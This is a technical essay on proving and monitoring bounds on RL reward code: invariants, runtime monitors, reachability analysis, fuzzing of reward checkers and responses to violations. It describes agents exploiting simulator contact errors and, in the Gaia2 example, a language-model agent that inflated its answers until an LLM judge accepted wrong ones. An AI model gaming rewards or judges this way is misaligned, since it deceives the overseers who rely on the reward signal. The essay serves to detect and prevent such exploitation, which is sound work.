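Limits on value estimates need more care, because the value of a state depends on future rewards. A monitor can confirm that the invariants have held so far, but not that they will hold for the rest of the episode. The value clipping that Adamczyk and colleagues tested leaves the final answer unchanged only if the limits are correct. If an agent can earn 10,000 on every step by overlapping the parts, the true value of its state is close to 10,000/(1 − 0.99), or a million, and clipping the estimate to 10,160 would make it far too low.

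If the training code ends the episode at the first invariant violation and gives that step a reward of 0, the limits hold for every episode, because 0 lies between −1.6 and 101.6.

### Invariants that link several variables

In the running example, each invariant limits a different term, so the analyzer loses nothing by treating them separately. But physical laws often connect variables. For example, a 1 kg tool with a limit on its total energy cannot be at its maximum speed and its maximum height at the same time.

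Suppose the designer adds a bonus of v + h, where h is the height of the tool in metres. With gravity at 9.81 m/s², the energy invariant becomes

½v² + 9.81h ≤ 50, with h ≥ 0.

Taken separately, v is at most 10 and h is at most 50/9.81, or 5.10, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 15.10. But a tool at that height and speed would have 100 joules, twice what the invariant allows.

To find the true maximum, start from the fact that (v − 9.81)² is never negative. Expanding the square and dividing by 2 × 9.81 gives

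v ≤ v²/(2 × 9.81) + 9.81/2.

Adding h to both sides gives

v + h ≤ (½v² + 9.81h)/9.81 + 4.905 ≤ 50/9.81 + 4.905 ≈ 10.00.

The bonus reaches this limit at v = 9.81 and h = 0.19. Separate intervals had given a limit 50% higher. If the designer had asked for a proof that the bonus never exceeds 12, interval arithmetic would have raised a false static alarm.

Splitting the range of v helps if the analyzer also works out the largest possible h for each piece. With ten pieces, the highest limit comes from v between 9 and 10, where h can be at most (50 − 40.5)/9.81 = 0.97, so the overall limit falls to 10.97. An analyzer that can handle the energy formula directly doesn't need to split the range.

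The link also makes the monitor stricter. A monitor that checked only v ≤ 10 and h ≤ 5.10 would accept a tool moving at 9 metres per second at a height of 5 metres. That tool has nearly 90 joules of energy, so a monitor that checks the energy reports it.

### Writing assumptions into the code

The assumptions behind a proof are easy to lose track of once the proof is finished. Many practical analyzers add assumptions that the programmer never sees, because they take shortcuts such as ignoring arithmetic overflow. In *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2012) had the analyzer write its assumptions into the program. The line `assumed P as a` records that the analyzer assumed P at that point, and names the assumption a. Each proved property then comes with a list of the assumptions its proof needed. If the list is empty, the proof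 is complete. Otherwise, a later tool needs to check only the cases in which the assumptions fail.

Their main example is a method that receives two objects, each holding a non-zero number, and should return a negative product. If the two numbers have the same sign, the method flips the sign of the first before multiplying. It has two bugs. The arithmetic can overflow and give a positive result, and if both arguments are the same object, flipping one number flips both. Clousot, a static checker, found neither bug because it ignored overflow and assumed the arguments were different objects. Pex, a tool that generates tests by looking for inputs that reach each branch of a program, found only the second bug.

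Christakis and colleagues then wrote Clousot's three assumptions into the method and had Pex test the condition

(all three assumptions hold) or (the result is negative).

Pex now found both bugs, because the assumptions added branches for it to explore. In another trial, the researchers spent two hours trying to verify a list library of about 270 lines, then used Pex to test what they had not verified. Pex generated 58% to 66% fewer tests than for the unverified library. These programs were small. For the measurements, the researchers modified a different verifier to imitate common shortcuts, although a later experiment tested Clousot's own assumptions.

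The same notation would suit reward code. The programmer or the analyzer would write `assumed d >= -0.001 as gap`, add similar lines for the energy and the joint, and mark the reward bound as proved under all three assumptions. A test generator could then look for inputs that break both an assumption and the bound, and it would probably find one like d = −0.0099 quickly. The generator would not show whether the simulator can produce that input.

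A training monitor should use a stricter test than the condition Pex checked, which fails only if an assumption and the guarantee both fail. A joint at 1.5 radians would pass that condition as long as the reward stayed in bounds, even if the agent had moved it there through a simulator bug. To catch exploitation, the monitor has to raise an alarm whenever an assumption fails, whatever the reward.

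*Explicit Assumptions*, by Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, describes an industrial project that managed its assumptions by hand. Its user-interface program had 61,000 lines in SPARK, a language designed for formal verification, and 26,000 lines in C, which the SPARK tools could not analyze. The team kept a table of ten assumptions that the SPARK proofs made about the C code, such as "no side effects" and "absence of run-time errors". It also recorded how it had checked each one, whether by automatic analysis, code review or testing. The method proved reliable, but keeping the table up to date over a long project cost time and money.

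A physics simulator is much like that C code, since the proof depends on it and the analyzer can't read it. Kanig and colleagues propose that verification tools print their assumptions with every result, in the form "A₁ and A₂ and … imply C". They call C a claim, not a guarantee, until someone has verified the assumptions. A simple program can then work out which claims to withdraw when an assumption is found to be false. In the running example, a violation of the joint limit would remove the bound on 0.5q, but the other two terms would still have a combined maximum of 101 before tolerances.

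### An agent that searches for violations

The main objection to a conditional bound, already raised in the case for unconditional ones, is that training makes invariant violations more frequent if they earn high reward. A courier's customers have no such reason to send heavier packages. Abadi and Lamport observe that no component behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. Their example is a circuit that receives a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, and their remedy is to exclude such inputs in the specification. That is reasonable if someone else is responsible for the voltage, but it doesn't stop a learning agent from reaching an excluded state that the simulator permits. Meyer likewise describes his rules as applying to a contract "between honest parties".

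In the running example, an overlap of 9.9 mm makes the first term 10,000, as much as 100 steps of perfect contact. If the agent reaches this overlap by chance for one step in every thousand episodes early in training, that adds an average of only 10 to the reward per episode, which is easy to miss. But an agent that learned to hold the overlap for 200 steps would earn 2 million. A low rate of violations before training, or under a random policy, is therefore poor evidence that violations will stay rare.

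This is a serious objection to stating invariants without checking them. It is weaker against a checked contract, whose proof does not assume that violations are rare. If the monitor checks every transition, the bound holds for every step before the first violation, however hard the agent has been searching. Training may even help test the simulator, since it steers the agent towards the errors that yield the most reward.

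The objection still holds for the step where an invariant fails, because the reward on that step can be anything. If the monitor only logs the failure, the learning algorithm will still train on the 10,000. A conditional bound therefore protects training only if the monitor can act on the failure, for instance by withholding the reward.

An engineer can clip the reward that the learning algorithm receives and still have the monitor check the original gap. This breaks Meyer's rule that a condition belongs in either the precondition or an `if` statement inside the routine, but never both. He argues that redundant checks make software more complicated and so less reliable. In reward code the duplication seems worth the small added complexity, since the clip limits what the agent can learn from a bad state and the alarm alerts the engineer to it.

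The objection also affects the choice of invariants. "The tool never moves faster than 10 metres per second" may be true of every policy trained so far only because moving faster earned no more reward. A change to the reward could make it false without any error in the simulator. An invariant should follow from the physics and the limits of the motors, whatever actions the agent takes. If it holds only for well-behaved policies, a runtime alarm will be weak evidence of a simulator error.

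Some exploits break none of the stated invariants. For example, the monitor would not detect a bug that let the tool pass through the table, because none of the three invariants involves the table. The reward would still be at most about 112.7 per step, but the agent could reach that reward sooner or more often than it should.

### Other contracts in reinforcement learning

The phrase "assume-guarantee reinforcement learning" already has another meaning. In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2024) use contracts to divide a task among several components. In one test, nine intersections form a grid, each with its own traffic light. Each light should keep the queue behind it to at most 20 cars for 100 steps, assuming the neighbouring lights do the same.

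Training treats the neighbours as an opponent that chooses the worst behaviour the assumption allows. For two components, Kazemi and colleagues prove that the probability of both succeeding is at least the product of their worst-case probabilities of success. For example, if each succeeds with probability at least 0.9 in the worst case, both succeed with probability at least 0.81.

Such contracts can become circular. If every intersection starts with too many cars, each one's assumption about its neighbours is false, and every contract holds even if no light keeps its cars within the limit. Induction solves this problem for simple safety goals. All the intersections start within the limit, and each stays within it for the next step if its neighbours are within it now. Kazemi and colleagues extend this reasoning to goals such as reaching a target. Dividing the task also saves training time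 when the components are alike. For a ring of 16 heated rooms, Kazemi and colleagues trained one controller on three rooms in 10 minutes on a laptop.

In their method, the contract describes what the agents should achieve, and software translates it into a reward. A contract for reward code instead limits the numbers that an existing reward function can return. The assumptions also differ, because a traffic light relies on its neighbours' behaviour, which training can improve, while a reward bound relies on the simulator, which training does not change.

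Mallozzi's doctoral thesis, *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2021), comes closer to combining the necessary parts. One of its papers applies formal verification to a reward function for a driving simulator. Another describes monitoring an agent as it explores a grid world and enforcing invariants on its behaviour, and three more use assume-guarantee contracts to specify goals and robot missions. However, the enforced invariants are rules for the agent, whereas a conditional reward bound depends on facts about the environment.

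## The case for computing reachable states, and the case for testing instead

A conditional reward bound depends on someone thinking of the right invariants. In the running example, nobody wrote an invariant about the table, so a tool that passes through it raises no alarm. Two other approaches don't need a list of invariants. One uses a model of the environment to compute which states can occur, and bounds the reward on those. The other tests the reward code or watches the agent for unusual behaviour, without proving a bound.

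### Pushing a set of states through a model

The reachable states are those that the environment can actually enter from its starting states under some sequence of actions. People who favour computing them regard an invariant such as d ≥ 0 as a consequence of the physics, which a computer can derive if it has a model of the physics. The simplest method repeats interval arithmetic at every step:

1. Put all the starting states in a box, with an interval for each variable.
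2. Push the box through the policy to get a box of possible actions.
3. Push both boxes through the dynamics model to get a box of possible next states, and widen it by the largest error the model can make.
4. Evaluate the reward code on the boxes to get an interval for the reward.
5. Repeat from the new box, adding up the reward intervals.

Suppose a policy halves the gap d between the two parts at every step, and the model's prediction of the next gap is never wrong by more than 1 mm. The parts start 40 to 50 mm apart, and v and q stay at 0.

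| Step | Gap d | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 50 mm | 16.7 to 20 |
| 1 | 19 to 26 mm | 27.8 to 34.5 |
| 2 | 8.5 to 14 mm | 41.7 to 54.1 |
| 3 | 3.25 to 8 mm | 55.6 to 75.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 to 5 mm | 66.7 to 94.1 |
| 5 | −0.69 to 3.5 mm | 74.1 to 107.4 |

The total reward for these six steps lies between 282 and 386. If the calculation continues, the lower end of the gap approaches −2 mm, because half of −2 mm is −1 mm and the model error subtracts another 1 mm. The reward therefore never exceeds 1/0.008, or 125, and this bound doesn't require anyone to state that d ≥ 0.

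The early rows of the table give much tighter limits than the conditional bound. A reward of 90 at step 1 is within the bound of 101.6 but unreachable according to the table, so it would indicate a fault in the simulator or the model.

However, the result depends heavily on the model error. With an error of 5 mm instead of 1 mm, the lower end of the gap approaches −10 mm, and the upper limit on the reward grows without bound. The table also covers only one policy, and training changes the policy constantly. The engineer must either repeat the calculation or allow for every possible action, which makes the boxes much larger.

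### Learned models

Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, used this kind of calculation to bound the return, the sum of rewards over several steps. They wanted robots whose returns would stay high despite small sensor errors. In their toy example, the state is a number s that starts at 1, and the agent's action a equals its observation of s, which can be wrong by up to 0.5. The reward is s + a, and the next state is s + a plus random noise that averages zero.

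If we ignore the noise, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the next state both lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The second observation can again be wrong by up to 0.5, so the second action lies between 1 and 3 and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The expected return over the two steps therefore lies between 4 and 8, whereas with perfect sensors it would be 6.

A real simulator is rarely written as a formula that an analyzer can use. Yang and colleagues' system, CAROL, therefore trains a neural network on the agent's experience to predict the next state and the reward. It passes boxes of possible states through this network and the policy, widening them to account for sensor error and model error, and takes the lowest possible return as a lower bound. It then averages this bound over many starting states. The training algorithm also uses the bound to make the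 policy easier to certify. Limiting simulator exploitation requires an upper bound on the return. The upper ends of the same intervals would give one, but Yang and colleagues computed only the lower bound.

The guarantee assumes that each prediction falls within a measured error ε of the truth with a given probability, 90% in the experiments. The proof multiplies these probabilities, so it guarantees at least a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that every prediction stays within ε over 10 steps, and only 12% over 20. To account for cases where a prediction misses by more than ε, the theorem subtracts a penalty, which grows with the number of steps, from the certified return. The certified returns reported in the experiments are calculated without this penalty.

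The penalty also assumes a limit on how steeply the reward can change. *From Global to Local* (2026) relies on a similar limit to bound the reward near a predicted trajectory. The reward can differ from its value on the trajectory by at most this limit times the distance from the trajectory. In the running example, the first term changes by at most 10,000 per metre while d ≥ 0, so an error of 1 mm changes it by at most 10. Near d = −0.01 there is no such limit, so a proof of this kind would still need a condition like d ≥ 0.

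Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated walking and running robots, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Its policies had better certified returns than those of the algorithm it builds on. But the certificates became weak after 10 steps for Ant, a four-legged robot, and after 20 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Treating the learned model as perfect raised the certified returns but didn't change the general trend, so much of the weakening probably came from the growing boxes rather than model error.

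A learned model may also miss exploits. If its training data includes episodes in which the agent exploited a bug, the model may treat the bug as ordinary physics, and the reachable set will then include the states reached through the exploit.

More recent work measures the model's error over whole trajectories. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, compare a learned model with the true environment on 1,000 trajectories and choose error margins that should cover 90% of new ones. They then compute boxes for 2,000 new starting states and count how many starts never lead to a box containing an unsafe state. The certified probability of staying safe is at least

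(share of starts that pass − √(ln(2/δ)/2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where N = 2,000 is the number of starts, α = 0.1 is the share of trajectories the margins may miss, and δ = 0.05 allows for an unlucky sample of starts. Even if every start passes, this comes to only 83%.

In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the policy trained with this method kept a high certified probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while no other method gave a useful guarantee beyond 20. Two other methods did about as well at flying drones, but only because their drones learned to stay roughly in place, which earned almost no reward. The method certifies safety rather than reward, but if an engineer defined "safe" as satisfying the invariants, it could estimate how likely they are to hold for the next 50 steps.

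The margins are valid only if later cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Wan and colleagues warn that training a policy against a checker breaks this condition. An agent learning to exploit a simulator is a clear example, because it moves towards states that the calibration data may not contain.

### Contact

Contact between bodies makes the calculation much harder. At step 5 in the table, the gap lies between −0.69 and 3.5 mm, so the parts may or may not have touched. Contact forces act only if they have, so the analysis must follow both cases. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) models contact so that a state that meets the condition for a switch can switch at once or carry on as before for a while, and a sound analysis must allow for both.

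If both cases stay possible for ten steps, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences of touching and not touching. The analyzer can save time by merging the states from all these sequences into one box, but the box also contains states that none of the sequences produce. Xie, Zhang and Alanwar (2025), in *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes*, find that existing ways of representing sets of reachable states either become too loose or grow exponentially after such switches, and propose a more compact one. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes efficient computation as a difficult problem when the dynamics are nonlinear. In many robot tasks, including the running example, most of the reward comes at or near contact, where these methods are weakest.

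### Model-checking the reward

In *MOVEMO*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues use a much simpler model of the environment and check a wider range of properties. They write the reward function as a set of state machines. For a simulated racing car, one machine tracks whether the car is in the centre of the road, near the edge, or off the road to the left or right. Each state has its own reward formula, and the agent receives a combination of the rewards from all the machines. The full reward function has 6 machines with 21 states in total.

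Before training, Mallozzi and colleagues used a model checker called UPPAAL to examine every combination of states and inputs. If a property fails, UPPAAL returns a counterexample, which the designer can use to correct the reward. Mallozzi and colleagues found and fixed several mistakes in their reward functions this way. One property they checked is that the speed reward must be negative whenever the car is on a straight road and more than 10 km/h below its target speed. A bound on the reward's size could not express this property.

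The environment in this model is only a set of signals, such as speed and road position. Each can take any value in a chosen range, at fixed intervals. Someone must still state the ranges, which act as simple invariants. The model has no dynamics, so the modelled car can go from 0 to 100 km/h in one step. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) goes further by checking the reward machine together with a model of the vehicle. One property it checks is that other rewards cannot make up for a loss of safety reward.

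Dividing the signals into fixed steps can hide errors. Suppose the checker tried the running example with gap values spaced 15 mm apart, including 0. The first term would be 100 at 0 mm and −200 at −15 mm, so the checker would confirm an upper limit of 100 and miss the infinite reward at −10 mm. Interval analysis avoids this error because it covers the values in between.

Contradictory conditions are another danger. A second property in the paper requires the total reward to be positive when the car is undamaged, in the centre of a straight road and close to its target speed. But the printed formula requires both a speed error below 10 and a speed more than 10 below the target. This is probably a misprint, but if the two quantities are the same, no state meets the condition and the property is true of any reward function. Contradictory invariants would make a conditional reward bound meaningless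 in the same way, but a runtime monitor would expose the mistake quickly because at least one invariant would fail at every step.

In the racing simulator, agents trained on the new reward learned to complete 20 laps without opponents in an average of 2.1 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for agents trained on an existing reward function. With opponents, they were slightly faster but spent more of their time stuck (37% compared with 30%). The two reward functions were designed differently, so the comparison can't show how much the checking helped.

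### Testing the reward code

People who prefer testing point out that a proof about a model doesn't show that the model is accurate, whereas a test runs the actual code. Fuzzing, a common form of testing, runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and looks for wrong outputs.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed the checkers that reward language models for correct answers. He wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic answers, for commands that a model sends to other software, and for short programs. One accepted any answer whose first number was correct. He paired each one with a stricter checker and used a generator to produce wrong answers designed to fool them. An answer that the faulty checker accepted and the stricter one rejected pointed to a possible exploit.

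Over ten runs, the faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict checkers accepted none. In arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number of accepted wrong answers from 100 to 28 out of 120, and then adding a check for contradictions did not reduce it further.

Ray also let a simple search program choose answers from a fixed pool, guided only by the faulty checker's verdicts. It found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, and within four attempts in all 100. These figures come from planted bugs and ready-made wrong answers, so they are weak evidence of how common such bugs are. In a test of existing software, the math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right number in passing without giving it as the final answer, and a user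 with looser rules might not count them as wrong.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) also provides evidence from real training runs, using programming tasks with about three tests each. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from a small language model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a set of about 100 extra ones. The count predicted well where training would later reward such solutions, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the rewarded solutions that failed the extra tests were actually wrong, and the rest reflected problems with the tests.

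But the models did not learn to exploit the weak tests. Wrong solutions were as common at the start of training as after 400 steps, and on new tasks these models did only 0.2 percentage points worse than models trained on the extra tests. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training might give a different result.

*Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a set of tasks for language-model agents, reports an exploit that developed during training. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, until the language model that judged them accepted wrong ones. A fuzzer with ready-made wrong answers could easily have missed this. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a check on answer style. They also test the checker by altering correct solutions in ways known to keep them correct or make them wrong.

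Ray's method of comparing two checkers would also work for robot rewards. An engineer could test the running example on random inputs alongside a version with the guard max(d, 0). The two would disagree only when d is negative, which would suggest the missing invariant d ≥ 0. With gaps drawn evenly from −50 to 50 mm and the other terms at 0, about 9% of the tests would also give a reward above the limit of 112.7.

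Passing many tests proves much less than a sound analysis does. If 3,000 random tests find no error, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of inputs drawn in the same way would cause an error. But training may lead an agent to those rare inputs.

### Watching the policy

An engineer can also test the agent. The easiest test is to watch for sudden rises in the return, but legitimate learning can also cause these, and some exploitation raises the return only gradually. Anomaly detection on policies compares the new policy with one the engineer trusts and raises an alarm if their behavior differs greatly. Researchers proposed this in 2022 after finding that more capable agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on but less of the true reward, which measures what their designers wanted. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once agents passed a certain level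 of capability, and the smooth results from weaker agents did not indicate that a drop was coming. The researchers offered several simple detectors as a starting point.

This kind of detector doesn't need a physics model or a list of invariants, but it does need a trusted policy, which an engineer training a robot on a new task may not have. An unusual policy can also be better than the trusted one, so an alarm shows only that someone should look at the behaviour.

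### Which faults each approach can find

The table compares the approaches on four faults. The first three are invented simulator faults in the running example, and the last is the Gymnasium bug in which the contact penalty was always 0. The entries in the reachable-states column apply when a program compares each simulated state with the computed box.

| Fault | Stated invariants | Reachable states | Testing |
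|---|---|---|---|
| Parts overlap by 9.9 mm | Found when it happens | Found if the model handles contact correctly | Fuzzing finds the high reward, but can't show whether the simulator allows the overlap |
| Tool passes through the table | Missed | Found if the model includes the table | A policy detector may find it |
| Gap falls from 45 mm to 1 mm in one step | Missed, since d ≥ 0 still holds | Found | A policy detector may find it |
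| Contact penalty is always 0 | Missed | Missed | Fuzzing finds it if a correct version is available for comparison |

Stated invariants have some advantages over the other two approaches. The conditional proof doesn't depend on the policy, so nobody has to repeat it during training. Checking an invariant such as d ≥ 0 takes one comparison per step, and the check still works at step 1,000, long after a computed box may have become too large to be useful. When an invariant fails, the engineer can see from the alarm which physical fact no longer holds, whereas an alarm from a policy detector leaves them to work out what the agent is doing.

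An engineer can use both approaches. If fuzzing finds a high reward at a negative gap, or a reachable-set calculation shows how far the gap can close in one step, the engineer can add that fact to the list of invariants.

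## Checking the invariants during training and responding to violations

An engineer who builds the monitor for a conditional bound must decide how often the monitor reads the state and what to do with the reward when an invariant fails. A poor response to a violation can train the agent to break invariants on purpose.

### From invariant to residual

The monitor turns each invariant into a residual, a number that is 0 or less when the invariant holds exactly and otherwise measures the size of the failure. It raises a runtime alarm when the residual exceeds the tolerance. With the tolerances used earlier, the running example needs three residuals:

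| Invariant | Residual | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 0 | −d | 0.001 m |
| energy ≤ 50 J | energy − 50 | 1 J |
| \|q\| ≤ 1.2 | \|q\| − 1.2 | 0.05 rad |

Residuals are worth logging as well as alarms. If the typical overlap grows from 0.1 mm to 0.9 mm over a training run, the agent may be learning to exploit the contact error, even though no alarm has gone off.

The limit of 50 joules is loose. An arm that normally has 5 joules could gain another 40 from a simulator error without breaking it. A stricter check compares the energy gained in a step with the work W that the motors did:

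residual = (energy after) − (energy before) − W.

For each joint, the work is the motor's torque times the angle the joint turned. If a motor applies 2 newton-metres while its joint turns 0.05 radians, it does 0.1 joules of work. If the arm's energy rises by 0.6 joules in that step, the residual is 0.5 joules. Friction only removes energy, so in a correct simulator the residual is never positive, apart from numerical error, as long as the arm's energy includes the energy stored in its springs. The proof of the reward bound still needs the 50-joule limit, because strong motors can drive the arm to any speed without making the residual positive.

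With a tolerance of 0.01 joules per physics step, an agent could gain 10 joules over 1,000 steps without triggering an alarm. The monitor should therefore also keep a running total of these errors for the episode, with a tolerance just above the simulator's ordinary energy drift.

### Every physics step or every agent step

Gymnasium's Ant and Pusher both run five physics steps per action. Hopper, a one-legged robot, runs four, each only 0.002 seconds long. The Farama Foundation recommends 0.01 to 0.1 seconds per action, so an action could cover as many as 50 steps of Hopper's length.

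Suppose the 1 kg tool in the running example slides towards the other part at 0.5 metres per second with its motors off, and each physics step lasts 0.01 seconds. At the second physics step, the parts overlap by 4 mm. The simulator then applies a contact force of 150 newtons, which changes the tool's velocity by 1.5 metres per second over the next step.

| Physics step | Gap d | Speed | Kinetic energy |
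|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 mm | 0.5 m/s, approaching | 0.125 J |
| 1 | 1 mm | 0.5 m/s, approaching | 0.125 J |
| 2 | −4 mm | 0.5 m/s, approaching | 0.125 J |
| 3 | 6 mm | 1 m/s, leaving | 0.5 J |
| 4 | 16 mm | 1 m/s, leaving | 0.5 J |
| 5 | 26 mm | 1 m/s, leaving | 0.5 J |

A monitor that reads the state once per action records gaps of 6 and 26 mm and misses the 4 mm overlap, which is detected by reading every physics step. Checking the energy balance reveals the error at either rate, because the tool has gained 0.375 joules without any work from the motors and still has that energy at the end of the action.

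One check per action is enough for the reward bound alone, because the reward code reads only the states at the start and end of the action. Detecting exploitation requires more frequent checks. In this example, the agent has found a way to double the tool's speed without penalty, yet every reward stays within the bound.

Even checks at the finer rate can miss violations. At 10 metres per second the tool moves 100 mm in one physics step, so it could pass through a part 50 mm thick without overlapping it in any recorded state. An invariant specifying which side of the part the tool must be on would catch this.

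Comparing three numbers with their tolerances takes almost no time. The monitor can read the gap that MuJoCo already computes, but if the collision code misses a contact, that gap will be missing or wrong too. Measuring overlap independently, from the shapes of the bodies, avoids this but takes more computation, so an engineer might do it less often.

### A wrapper around the step function

In the sketch below, each call to `env.step` advances the physics by one step and returns an observation and an end-of-episode flag. The wrapper repeats the action five times, checks the invariants after each repetition, and computes the reward only if they all held.

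```python
def monitored_step(action):
    start = env.state()
    alarms = []
    for i in range(5):                         # physics steps per action
        before = env.state()
        obs, ended = env.step(action)          # one physics step
        after = env.state()
        for inv in invariants:
            residual = inv.residual(before, action, after)
            if not residual <= inv.tolerance:  # also true for NaN
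                alarms.append((inv.name, i, residual))
        if alarms or ended:
            break
    if alarms:
        log(alarms, before, action, after)
        return obs, 0.0, True                  # no reward, episode over
    return obs, reward(start, action, after), ended
```

Because the check comes first, the reward code never runs on a gap of −0.01 and cannot divide by zero. The log keeps the action and the state before the failure so that an engineer can replay the step. `env.state()` must return a copy because many simulators overwrite their state in place. Without a copy, `before` and `after` would be the same object, and any invariant that compares them would be checking a state against itself.

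In some Gymnasium environments, a wrapper can check every physics state without changes to the environment's code. Hopper has a `frame_skip` argument that sets the number of physics steps per call, which would need to be 1. Hopper's own reward then covers 0.002 seconds instead of 0.008. An engineer who wants to keep that reward should average it over each group of four calls, because adding the values would make it four times too large. The limit of 1,000 steps per episode also has to rise to 4,000.

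### Checks that come with the simulators

Gymnasium's walking-robot environments include simple monitors. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, an episode ends by default when any value in the state stops being finite or when the torso's height leaves the range from 0.2 to 1 metre. The source code of MushroomRL, another library of training environments, contains the same two checks. The height range has to suit the robot. The Farama Foundation narrows it to between 0.48 and 0.68 metres in its example of loading a different four-legged robot into Ant.

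The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* lists stricter conditions. The torso must stay above 0.7 metres and lean by less than 0.2 radians, and every other position and velocity the agent observes must lie between −100 and 100. The agent receives velocities clipped to the range −10 to 10, but the check uses the values before clipping. A monitor that read the clipped velocities could never detect a violation of the velocity limit, because those values always stay within 10 of zero.

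Most of these conditions detect a fall, which is a task failure rather than evidence of a simulator error. Hopper has no upper limit on height, so a contact error that threw the robot into the air could pass every check.

Ending the episode also doesn't cancel the reward for the last step. Ant now withholds its "healthy" bonus of 1 on a step that fails the checks, but its documentation doesn't mention this condition for the forward reward, which is the distance moved forward divided by 0.05 seconds. If a contact error threw the robot 10 metres forward and more than a metre up during one action, the episode would end and the agent would receive a forward reward of 200. That is about as much as it would earn from 100 steps of walking at 1 metre per second, at about 2 per step before penalties.

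MuJoCo sets aside a fixed amount of memory before the simulation starts and raises an error if the simulation needs more. This limit may stop a simulation that has gone badly wrong, but it doesn't check the physics.

### Responding to a violation

The table compares the main responses to violations. In it, "bound" means the limits on an episode's total reward, for the data that the learning algorithm actually uses.

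| Response | Does the bound hold? | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Log the violation and carry on | No | To exploit the error, if it pays |
| End the episode, keep the last reward | Not always, because the last reward can be any size | To exploit the error once per episode, if that pays enough |
| End the episode, replace the last reward | Yes, with a suitable replacement | To avoid violations, if continuing is worth more |
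| Replace the reward and carry on | Yes, if the reward code stores nothing between steps | To avoid the failing states, but not what they lead to |
| Discard the episode | Yes, for the remaining episodes | Nothing directly |
| Reduce the episode's weight | Not always | To prefer smaller violations, if returns are positive |
| Stop the run | Yes, if it stops before learning from the failure | Nothing |

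The wrapper above ends the episode and gives the last step a reward of 0. That works in the running example, where an honest agent earns positive rewards and loses them if the episode ends early. In Pusher, however, every reward is a penalty. Suppose an agent there loses 0.5 per step, or 50 over an episode of 100 steps. If it breaks an invariant after 10 steps and the episode ends with a reward of 0, it loses only 5, so it would learn to break an invariant as soon as possible.

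A safer replacement gives the agent the lowest possible reward for the failed step and every step it skipped, all at once. If the lower limit is l per step and m steps remain, counting the failed one, the last reward is m × l. In the running example, with l = −1.6 and a violation at step 50 of 200, 151 steps remain and the last reward is −241.6. This is below the single-step limit, but the episode total cannot fall below −320, the lower limit already proved. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no fixed episode length, the last reward is −1.6/(1 − 0.99) = −160.

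The wrapper must also report a violation as termination rather than truncation, which is Gymnasium's term for cutting an episode off, for example at a time limit. Many learning algorithms add an estimate of future reward when an episode is truncated. If the wrapper reported a violation as truncation, these algorithms would credit the agent with the reward they estimate would follow from the impossible state.

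Replacing the reward for a violating step and continuing the episode keeps each step's reward within its bounds, but the agent can still benefit from the violation later. If the tool jumps through the table, the agent loses one step's reward but saves 50 steps of moving around it. The agent also keeps learning from states it could not have reached without the violation.

Discarding an episode that violates an invariant removes the exploit's reward but doesn't penalize the agent for the exploit. An agent that is doing badly can even avoid being trained on its low reward by breaking an invariant before the episode ends, because the whole episode is then discarded. If 90% of episodes contain a violation, training also needs ten times as much simulation to collect the same amount of data.

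Like ending an episode early, reducing its weight can benefit an agent that is incurring penalties. A weight of 0.25 lowers a return of 200 to 50 but raises a return of −50 to −12.5. A small weight also doesn't restore the bound, because an infinite reward stays infinite at any positive weight.

Stopping the run makes sense for faults that should never occur, such as a NaN in the state. It would be wasteful for ordinary contact errors, since one false runtime alarm could end a run that has been training for days. A sensible default is probably to log every alarm, end the episode with the penalty described above, and stop the run only if alarms become common.

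### Discarding and weighting in IndustReal

The most direct test of such responses comes from robotic assembly. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated arm to put pegs into holes 0.5 to 0.6 mm wider than the pegs. They consider it unavoidable that contact simulators will let solid parts overlap to some extent, especially at real-time speeds, and warn that an agent can exploit this to earn reward in ways that are unlikely to work on a real robot. To counter this, their simulation-aware policy update changes how much the agent learns from an episode in which the parts overlap.

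The check picks 1,000 points on and inside the peg, finds their positions relative to the socket, and measures how deep each point has sunk into the socket's solid material. The largest depth is the residual. The program computes it from the shapes of the parts, independently of the contact forces. Because the check runs only once per episode, it would miss an overlap that had cleared by then.

Tang and colleagues compared four strategies:

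- The baseline ignored overlap.
- Filtering discarded the return of any episode with an overlap of more than 1 mm.
- Weighting multiplied the return by 1 − tanh(depth/ε), where ε sets the scale. The weight is 1 with no overlap, 0.54 at a depth of ε/2, 0.24 at ε and 0.04 at 2ε.
- The combined strategy discarded episodes above 1 mm and weighted the others.

They then tested the trained policies in simulation, with 1,000 trials for each of five random seeds. They counted a trial as a success if the peg went into the hole, then repeated the count with limits of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 mm on the overlap. The baseline, filtering alone and weighting alone each succeeded in at most 40% of trials, both with no limit and with the 0.5 mm limit. The combined strategy succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials across all the limits.

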